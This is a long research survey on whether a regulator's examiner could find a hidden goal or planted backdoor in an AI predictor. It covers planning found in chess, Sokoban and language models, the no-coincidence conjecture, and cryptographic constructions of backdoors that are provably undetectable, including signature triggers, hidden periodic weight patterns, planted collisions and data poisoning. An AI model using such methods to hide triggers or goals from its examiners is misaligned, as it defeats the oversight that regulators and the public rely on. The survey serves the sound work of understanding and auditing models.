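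This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what "search" usually means. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it considers alternative sequences and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies a great deal with the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's components with sparser ones that are easier to interpret. They could then follow individual tactical considerations through the network, and found that it handles several in parallel.

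Jenner and colleagues dropped the puzzles that Leela got wrong, and their reason is the most important detail for someone looking for an unknown goal. The puzzle database gave the best line of play, so they knew which future moves to look for. When Leela chose a different move, it might have been looking ahead along some other line, but they note that this would be hard to show without knowing the line. The regulator's examiner has the same difficulty with every question, because the examiner doesn't know which plan to look for.

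Detecting look-ahead in a network is not enough to predict its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same chess network by passing each layer's activations directly to the output stage, which shows the move the network would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they found that the look-ahead was working normally but later layers had overridden it.

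In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% for the puzzles the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play, and when they steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. An examiner who had studied only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong moves. A consistent preference for safe play decided those moves, largely after the look-ahead was complete. Just before the network's last feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved.

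Even without finding a search, comparing intermediate answers with final ones might also expose a predictor that computes honest estimates and then alters them. It would not expose a predictor that relies on a distorted representation of the drug throughout.

### Planning in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels when they get extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that they were planning.

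Bush and colleagues predicted that the agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They could read both from the activations with simple probes. Together, the directions for individual squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time. The agent seemed to build the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

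To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to favour the long route. The agent followed the edited plan for its own movements in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and for pushing a box in 56–81%. Adding random directions of similar size succeeded in 4–34%. This is good evidence that the plans influence the agent's moves.

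Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels (grids of activations that match the layout of the board) and identified 59 that hold planned paths. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. They also found weights that extend a path one square at a time, and others that mark obstacles with negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. They used this understanding to get an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

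This is one of the most complete accounts of planning in a trained network, and it still left 21 of the 96 channels without a label. Those channels probably matter little for ordinary Sokoban, but the solve rate is an average, so it is a poor measure of anything that acts rarely.

Like Arghal and colleagues in their grid experiment, all of these researchers began with knowledge that the regulator's examiner would lack.

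| Study | What the researchers already knew | What the examiner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | The best line of play in each puzzle | The outcome that the predictor favours |
| Sandmann and colleagues | The correct move, and where earlier work had found look-ahead | The honest probability, and a mechanism that someone had already mapped |
| Bush and colleagues | The object of the game, and two likely building blocks of a plan | A good guess at how the network represents approvals |
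| Taufeeque and colleagues | Probes that already worked, and a network laid out like the board | Parts of the network with an obvious meaning |

The experiments don't show how often the same methods would miss planning towards an unknown outcome, and the regulator needs that rate to interpret a negative result.

### Planning in language models

The regulator's predictor would probably resemble a language model more than a Sokoban agent. In language models, even deciding what counts as planning is difficult. Many experiments look for planning by training a probe to predict a later word from the current activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that such a probe could also succeed on a model that only counts in twos (0, 2, 4, 6), which requires no plan.

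The paper proposes a stricter definition with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word later, and the same representation must cause it to produce a context into which the word fits. For example, a model meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that changes the output when researchers intervene on it. A probe alone can therefore produce a false positive.

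The amount of planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained small models on artificial problems and measured how strongly the computation before the first output was related to later outputs. On sentences generated from a formal grammar, it was related mainly to the next few tokens, but the relationship extended much further when the task was finding paths through a graph. An examiner who tests only the first kind of task could wrongly conclude that a model hardly plans at all.

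Methods that look for planned words have almost nothing to find in a predictor whose whole answer is one number, whether or not it has a goal. If such a predictor does plan, it will be working out what happens in the world after someone reads the number, and an examiner would have to distinguish this from ordinary forecasting.

### Whether surprising behaviour must have an explanation

Looking for search may be too narrow. A predictor that helped one manufacturer across thousands of varied questions would be very unlikely to do so by chance, and one might expect some feature of its weights to explain it. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, states the most precise version of this idea as a conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there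 is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

The conjecture replaces neural networks with a simpler object, a reversible circuit. The circuit takes a string of 3*n* bits and returns another string of 3*n* bits, and no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence, called property *P*, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

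To see how unlikely this is, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all the strings. Fixing the last *n* bits at zero leaves 2*n* bits free, so there are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs to consider. Each has a chance of 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros. If these chances are roughly independent, the probability that it never happens is

(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2*n*</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>.

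When *n* is 10, there are about a million such inputs, and about 1,024 of them should produce a matching output. The probability that none does is about 10<sup>−445</sup>.

Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns the *n* zeros into *n* ones, so it can never return a string that ends in zeros. Here the reason is obvious from the design. The conjecture is that every circuit with property *P* has a reason of some kind, and that someone could write it down briefly enough for a computer to check. More exactly, it asserts that there is a fast checking program which takes a circuit and an "advice string" and meets two conditions:

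- For every circuit that has property *P*, there is an advice string of reasonable (polynomial) length that makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The second condition stops the program from accepting everything. The program may still accept a few circuits that lack the property, so an advice string is weaker than a proof. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

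The Alignment Research Center proposed the conjecture without a proof. Its researchers suspect that, if the conjecture is true, nobody could prove or refute it from the standard axioms of mathematics. They would still hope to find a checking program that seems to work. They say that if the conjecture is false, they might lose faith that neural networks have explanations of this kind.

Random circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a first step towards closing the gap in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The estimate above multiplies probabilities as though the circuit's outputs were independent, so a version for networks needs random networks whose outputs are close to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when very wide networks with random weights have this property. The activation function,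 the simple non-linear rule that each unit applies to its input, must have an average value of zero when the input follows a standard normal distribution.

The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average output is positive. Under the settings that Dunbar and Aaronson use, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. ReLU passes if a constant is subtracted from it, and the tanh function passes unchanged. For networks that pass, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property, which is that no input in a given set produces an output whose values are all negative.

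Dunbar and Aaronson think their conjecture matters a good deal for efforts to understand AI systems from the inside. If it is true and someone finds an accurate checking program, that would be evidence that rare behaviour comes with detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Their own result covers only networks with random weights, not trained ones, though random networks provide a baseline for comparison.

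Even if the conjecture is true, the laboratory's staff might not find what they were looking for. The explanation of a network's behaviour could be a long list of habits, with no search in it. The tic-tac-toe table has a very short explanation, that a search program produced it, and anyone can check this by running the program again. This explains where the table came from, but the table itself does no searching.

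The conjecture is also only that a suitable advice string exists, and it gives no method for finding one. A short explanation can be easy to check but extremely hard to find. If someone multiplies two large primes, the primes are a short explanation of the result, and anyone can check it with one multiplication. Recovering the primes from the result is so hard that much of modern encryption has relied on that difficulty.

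*Competing with sampling*, a later post from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. It suggests a stronger principle, under which an "explaining" algorithm would run alongside training, take about as long, and build up an explanation of the network as the network developed. The center's researchers don't expect people to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Another program would use it to estimate things such as how often the network's outputs would be catastrophic. So far, the researchers report progress on much simpler cases, including random networks and trained networks with two layers.

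In this proposal, the explaining algorithm receives the same random numbers that the training algorithm used, so it can follow every step of training. A regulator who receives only the finished weights cannot do this, and cryptographers have shown that a dishonest developer can exploit that limitation.

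## Asking whether any examiner could find the trace: backdoors proved undetectable

In the failures described so far, a better probe or a longer list of questions might have exposed the favouritism. But in 2022 cryptographers proved that a network can be altered in ways that no method running in a feasible time can detect, including methods nobody has invented yet. Their proofs concern a dishonest developer, so we will assume here that the laboratory has deliberately tampered with the regulator's predictor and kept a secret that lets it change the answers.

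In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a network for deciding on loans. The bank tries the network on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells applicants advice on which few digits of their application to change so that the network approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in several settings no test could detect such a backdoor.

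### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, which takes data and returns a network. The dishonest developer runs a different algorithm, which returns an altered network and a secret backdoor key. Whoever holds the key can slightly change an input so that the altered network gives the opposite answer. If the network returns a number, as the regulator's predictor does, the key holder can push that number close to either extreme.

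The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible algorithm can tell the altered networks from the honest ones. An algorithm is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter *n*. For every such algorithm, the gap between how often it flags altered networks and how often it flags honest ones must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> and every other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. A backdoor may be undetectable only under black-box access or, more strongly, under white-box access as well.

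This definition covers every test that a computer can run in a feasible time, including accuracy measurements, consistency tests, calibration checks, probes and activation patching. A network with an undetectable backdoor must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would reveal the difference. The tests might still flag a network with a white-box undetectable backdoor, but they would flag honest networks just as often.

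The definition is also relative to a particular honest training algorithm. An alteration that is undetectable among networks from one algorithm could be detectable among networks from another, so a proof for one kind of network doesn't automatically apply to others.

The 2022 proofs all assume that some mathematical problem cannot be solved quickly. Each proof shows how to turn a working detector into a fast solution to that problem, so if the assumption holds, nobody can have such a detector.

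### A backdoor behind a digital signature

A fixed password is the simplest version of the first construction. Suppose the altered predictor checks whether the last decimal places of the measurements in an application spell out a secret code of 2,048 bits. If they do, it returns whatever answer the application requests. Otherwise it behaves normally. A random application matches the code with a probability of 2<sup>−2048</sup>, which is less than 10<sup>−616</sup>, so testing the predictor on random applications has practically no chance of finding the code. But the weights must contain the code, and anyone who found it there could use it.

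Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The maker keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but having that key doesn't help them to produce one. The altered network contains only the verification key. It treats its input as having three parts: the main content *w*, a bit *y* that stands for the answer the developer wants, and a possible signature σ. If *h* is the original network, the altered network returns

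- (−1)<sup>*y*</sup>, if σ is a valid signature of *w* and *y*;
- *h*(*w*, *y*, σ), otherwise.

The two networks can differ only on an input that carries a valid signature, and anyone who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature. So no feasible search will find even one input on which they differ. This holds even for an examiner who has all the weights, since the verification key is safe to publish. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help either, because a signature on one message can't be used to sign another. The method works on any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

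However, an examiner with the weights could inspect the signature-checking circuit directly, as Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit in their main construction. They showed that one version fits into four layers and thought it would look more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that it would escape notice. An examiner who knew what to look for would probably find the check in a small network. This is less certain in a network with billions of weights, since researchers have not fully labelled even a small Sokoban network.

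If a regulator tried to disrupt the backdoor with extra training, the training would tend to leave the signature check unchanged. Training changes a weight only if a small change to that weight would affect the output. On ordinary inputs the signature check always returns "invalid", and small changes to its weights usually don't affect that result. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a developer can rebuild any network, at roughly three times the size, so that this kind of training never changes it.

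The backdoor leaves a trace in the weights, and its effect on the answers would be obvious if anyone triggered it. But no set of questions an examiner could write would reveal it, because writing a question that triggers the backdoor is infeasible. Only an examiner who can see the weights could still find the trace.

### A periodic pattern hidden in random weights

The second construction withstands white-box access, but for a much narrower class of networks. It applies to random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training a classifier with one hidden layer. The classifier is

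*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(⟨*g*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*⟩ + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)) ).

Here ⟨*g*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of *g*<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*. The developer draws each vector *g*<sub>*i*</sub> at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and each offset *b*<sub>*i*</sub> at random between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

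The dishonest developer chooses a secret vector *s*, the key, and draws the *g*<sub>*i*</sub> from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a hidden regularity: ⟨*g*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn. The full turns have no effect, but the half turn reverses the cosine's sign. Every term in the sum therefore changes sign, as does the sum itself, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Most entries of *s* can be zero, which keeps the change to the input small.

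Plotted as points in space, an unaltered set of vectors *g*<sub>*i*</sub> forms a round cloud. The altered set looks just as round from nearly every angle, but exactly side-on to *s* it appears as thin parallel layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

The claim that nobody can spot the layers depends on the difficulty of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), in which *y* is a random Gaussian vector. The solver must decide whether the *z* values are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of *y*, or fractional parts of γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e*, where *u* is a secret direction, γ is a fixed multiplier and *e* is a small random error. In the second case, the vectors *y* whose *z* is near one half form the pancake-shaped layers.

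Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their proof converts a fast method for this problem into a fast quantum algorithm for finding those vectors. Even if the method works only on typical random instances of the problem, the resulting algorithm works on every lattice, including the hardest ones.

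Suppose someone has a detector for altered classifiers and a batch of vectors that are either Gaussian or pancakes. They can use the batch as the *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, carry out the rest of the training honestly, and run the detector on the result. The result is an honest classifier if the vectors were Gaussian and an altered one if they were pancakes, so they can use the detector to distinguish the two kinds of vectors, which was assumed to be hard.

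Spectral tests, a common way of looking for backdoors, search for directions in which a set of vectors varies by an unusual amount. They fail here because the amount of variation along *s* is almost exactly normal. If the key has 100 non-zero entries, its length in this construction is 2√100 = 20, so the layers are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, and about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. Together, these thin, evenly spaced layers have practically the same mean and variance as a smooth bell curve. The gaps between layers show only in a very fine histogram along the right direction. Along a direction two degrees off, the density would rise and fall by less than one part in 5,000. In 100 dimensions, almost every direction is close to a right angle from the secret one, so a random guess has practically no chance of being close enough to reveal the gaps.

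Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, ran six statistical tests on the weights and outputs of an altered classifier and found no significant difference from an unaltered one. The theory predicts this result, but it is weak evidence by itself, since standard tests are much less powerful than the best algorithm someone might devise. Collins and colleagues also caution that they used at most 128 input dimensions and did not show that the problem is hard at that size. The theorem describes what happens as the networks grow, and a small instance could be easy to solve.

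Only the random numbers differ between honest and dishonest training, so the laboratory could prove to the regulator that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the model could still contain the backdoor. The regulator would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. Collins and colleagues add that if the developer used the key often, the same difference might show up in logs of submitted inputs. The construction's biggest limitation is that its network has only one hidden layer, whose weights are never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with ReLU units, based on a different hard problem, but it also has a single hidden layer. They describe the work as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor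 could survive in a network whose weights are all trained.

If the assumption holds, this result shows that no examiner with realistic computing power could find the layers in the networks it covers. The layers are still there, and an examiner with unlimited time could find them by trying every direction.

### Deep networks in which the trace almost disappears

A small change to the pancakes gives a different kind of backdoor, which is the version Vaikuntanathan and colleagues teach. If ⟨*g*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*⟩ is close to a whole number, adding *s* to an input shifts every cosine by full turns, so the output stays the same. The key holder can then produce two very different inputs with the same output, which cryptographers call a collision.

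Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted collisions in networks with many layers. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable: the honest and altered networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so unlimited computing power barely helps a detector. They place three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix that turns *n* numbers into a smaller number, *m*. Training never changes this matrix.
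- The later layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The second constraint rules out many ordinary designs. A classifier that ends with ten scores usually has to compress its data somewhere after the first layer, which merges inputs that were far apart. The regulator's predictor, which ends with a single number, would normally violate the constraint too. But the constraint is needed only to prove that outsiders cannot find collisions, so the altered matrix would be just as hard to detect in a network that violated it.

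The developer picks a secret vector *z* whose entries are all 1 or −1, then randomly draws a first-layer matrix *A* for which *Az* ≈ 0. For any input *x*, *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for *x* + *z* as for *x* and return nearly the same output, even though every entry of the input has changed. The developer has less control than in the 2022 constructions, because adding *z* can only preserve the network's answer, not set a new one.

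#### Why the alteration is so hard to see

Suppose that *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100. For an ordinary random matrix, each of the 100 entries of *Az* has a typical size of √10,000 = 100. The developer wants every entry to be smaller by a factor of about 2<sup>100</sup>. For any given vector of 1s and −1s, the chance of this is roughly (2<sup>−100</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, ignoring constant factors. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> such vectors, so an ordinary random matrix will typically have many that meet a slightly looser target.

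So honest networks have colliding inputs too. Planting a collision makes some matrices more likely, in proportion to the number of suitable vectors they contain. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this number varies little from one honest matrix to another, so planting hardly changes the distribution. The distance between the two distributions is of order √(*m*/*n*), which is 0.1 in the example if we ignore hidden factors. That distance is the largest possible gap between a detector's alarm rates on altered and honest networks, so a detector that flagged 45% of honest networks could flag at most 55% of altered ones.

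A very simple test, adding up the squares of the weights, achieves part of that gap. In an honest matrix of this size, the total is 1,000,000 on average. In an altered one, each of the 100 rows has almost no component in the direction of *z*, which would normally add about 1 to the total, so the average is about 999,900. The total varies from matrix to matrix with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the shortfall of 100 gives the test an edge of only about three percentage points on a single network. An examiner with 800 separately generated networks from the same developer could expect an average shortfall of two standard errors.

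This edge makes the guarantee weaker in one respect than the 2022 guarantee, under which a feasible detector's edge vanishes faster than any power of 1/*n*. But this guarantee holds even against detectors with unlimited time.

#### What the developer gains

Collisions exist in every such network, so the developer's advantage is knowing one. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage by "backdoor strength", the smallest difference in output that a feasible search can achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference the key holder ever has to accept. A strength above 1 means that the key helps. They prove a strength of order 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>, assuming that Learning With Errors, the older problem behind much of lattice cryptography, is hard.

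In the example, 2<sup>100</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The full formula also divides by √(*nm*), which is 1,000 here, and by a factor for distortion in the later layers. For a network with ten layers and a common type of unit, that factor could be as large as 10<sup>20</sup> even if the later weight matrices add no distortion. Dividing by both would still leave a strength of about 10<sup>7</sup>.

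Their experiments support the claim about strength better than the claim about detection. In single-layer tests with 100 inputs, the planted vector gave an output of around 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But the planted vector was far stronger than the theorem allows, so the altered matrices were no longer statistically close to unaltered ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no feasible test could tell them apart, but leave the question open. They also trained a deep network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. The backdoor worked, but √(256/784) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at that size.

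Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below 1 by the same measure, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This flaw means that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs crafted to mislead the network) than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, because a keyless method that worked noticeably better on altered networks than on honest ones would be a detector, which the proof rules out. Honest networks of this type must therefore be about equally easy to fool, so the developer gained little by tampering.

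The 2026 result comes close to refuting the claim that a trace exists, because a comparable honest network also has colliding inputs. The secret vector may be written down only in the developer's records, so the regulator could learn more from them than from the weights.

### Larger and more ordinary models

None of these white-box proofs applies to a fully trained language model. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, overcome this limit with obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code without changing what the program does. Their backdoor works with any training method and extends to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text, but it is undetectable only if honest developers also obfuscate their networks. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical. They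 also describe two 2026 papers on image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues prove computational undetectability for backdoors in pre-trained classifiers, and Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor withstood several defences in experiments.

A regulator who can only query a model is in a worse position, because the signature construction can plant a backdoor in any classifier. Altering each input slightly before it reaches the network can disable some of these backdoors, but this run-time defence does not detect them in the weights. All of the proofs concern backdoors planted deliberately, so whether they apply to a goal depends on how the goal got into the network.

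### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

The three main results would suffer differently if their assumptions turned out to be false.

| Backdoor | Assumption | What the proof would no longer rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | One-way functions exist | An examiner who forges a signature and triggers the backdoor |
| Random Fourier features | Short vectors in arbitrary lattices are hard to find | A fast detector that sees the hidden layers |
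| Deep networks | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for strength | Outsiders who find collisions, in honest and altered networks alike |

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal Claude model. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the results include an algorithm that solves some of the lattice problems behind two encryption standards faster than earlier methods, but only for very large keys, and it needs a large quantum computer. A panel of 21 experts described the scale of the attack as "galactic", meaning far beyond anything practical.

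That is reassuring for people who use encryption, but less so for these theorems, which are about growth as *n* increases. A fast enough algorithm could refute them even if it were useless at every practical size. A better reason to think they survive is that the new attack targets a different problem, which Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* identifies as Module-LWE. That problem uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, which the lattices in the backdoor proofs lack. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

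Two days later the US National Security Agency asked operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses found by researchers at the two companies. It adds that, as of 5 December, there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use. Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell whether those weaknesses affect the problems that matter here.

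*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) does concern lattices without extra structure. It proves that an algorithm can solve Learning With Errors, for some ranges of its parameters, in about 2<sup>*n*/ln ln *n*</sup> time, ignoring constants in the exponent. This is faster than 2<sup>*n*</sup>, but not by much, because ln ln *n* is 1.9 when *n* is 1,000 and only 2.6 when *n* is a million. The backdoor proofs assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and Hu's algorithm is far slower than polynomial time.

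Mistakes in the constructions may be a bigger risk than failure of the assumptions. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic schemes and found eight that failed at settings or claims their designers had stated. Every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". The 2022 backdoor's low strength is a flaw at that level. Collins and colleagues found that the proof in the same work also chooses a constant without careful justification. They explain how to repair this gap, which affects only how reliably the key works, so the proof that no feasible detector exists still holds.

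## Asking how a hidden goal could have got into the network

Each of the backdoor proofs assumes a dishonest developer who alters the network and keeps a key. If the laboratory is instead honest, and the regulator's predictor picked up its favouritism during training without anyone noticing, then nobody chose a signing key or a secret vector, and the theorems do not apply directly. Similar results might still hold, depending on how the goal got into the weights.

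### Routes into the weights

A developer can plant a trigger by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair triggered inputs with the wrong answers. A developer who controls the training run can instead rig the random numbers it uses, or edit the weights afterwards. A goal can also arise without anyone planting it, if ordinary optimisation favours networks that have one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) sorted published backdoors by how they get into the network. The table below follows that scheme and adds some constructions the paper left out.

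| Route | Constructions that use it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training data | Triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word choice | None proved, though they evade particular detectors |
| Random numbers used in training | Random Fourier features; deep networks with a random first layer | Undetectable even to an examiner with the weights |
| Direct editing of the weights | The signature check; cryptographic circuits compiled into a language model | No feasible search finds a trigger |
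| Editing followed by obfuscation | Obfuscated networks and language models | Undetectable with the weights, if honest developers obfuscate too |
| Ordinary optimisation | None, since nobody plants anything | No theorem either way |

All the guarantees are for methods that bypass the labels. Bogdanov and colleagues' deep-network construction changes only how the developer generates the first layer, and the data and weight updates are the same as in honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could meet their white-box standard, because existing defences detect statistical marks that poisoning leaves. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) argue that trained networks already contain internal directions that would serve as backdoors, but someone still has to choose a direction, amplify it and design an input that uses it.

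The regulator can close some of these routes. A developer can prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, but it might still have rigged the random numbers the algorithm used. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several servers could generate the numbers jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the regulator knows which algorithm to ask for, and it may not, since a regulator that buys a predictor is usually paying for the laboratory's expertise as well as its computers.

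### What labels can install

Kaneko's main result concerns poisoned labels. Let *V* be the trigger rule, so that *V*(*x*) is 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses a distribution, draws inputs from it, labels each one with *V*, and trains a network on them. The labels and the choice of distribution may depend on *V*, but nothing else in the training may, including the architecture and the random numbers. The installation succeeds if the network misbehaves on nearly all the triggers from that distribution and on very few of the other inputs.

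The central lemma is that any procedure which can do this is also a learning algorithm for *V*. To prove it, call the labelled examples *S* and the resulting network Train(*S*). Let *B*(*M*, *x*) be a quick check of whether network *M* misbehaves on input *x*, and define

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*).

This *h* is a program, trained on labelled examples, that predicts whether a new input is a trigger. It makes exactly the same mistakes as the backdoor. If the backdoor fails to fire on 5% of triggers and fires wrongly on 2% of other inputs, then *h* misclassifies at most 5% of inputs. The training depends on *V* only through the labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect an equally good *h*.

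If a feasible algorithm can learn the rule, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If no feasible algorithm can learn it, nobody can install it through labels, because training that succeeded would itself be a feasible algorithm for learning it. Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

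Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with a fixed phrase. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same model to say whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers each, they scored as follows, where 0.50 is chance:

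| Rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

The last column shows that the models memorised many of the hard examples without finding the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptography to explain the failure. Kaneko attributes it to a known weakness of gradient-based training, which is also poor at learning whether a count is odd or even. A specialised algorithm might recover the weights of the hard rule, but the attacker did not use one.

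The same was true of three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. Average accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 for the attacker and from 0.80 to 0.88 for the defender.

#### How much this helps an examiner

The lemma is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a network has one. It assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, and a regulator who had those would already know that the predictor had a backdoor. The fixed 2,048-bit password, for instance, is very easy to learn from a few labelled examples, but someone querying the network without them has practically no chance of discovering it.

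Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule. In this test, the backdoor fired only when an input contained all of a set of one to ten strings. The defender used an existing method to search inside the backdoored model for strings that made the fixed phrase more likely, then labelled inputs by whether the model produced the phrase. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. These are good results for the defender, but the search relied on having a fixed phrase to test for, which an examiner who doesn't know which outcome a predictor favours would lack.

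The check *B* causes a similar problem. It is simple when misbehaviour means printing a fixed phrase, but not when it means giving an estimate that is three points too high. If the examiner had such a check, the most direct way to recognise triggers would be to run the suspect network and apply the check to its output.

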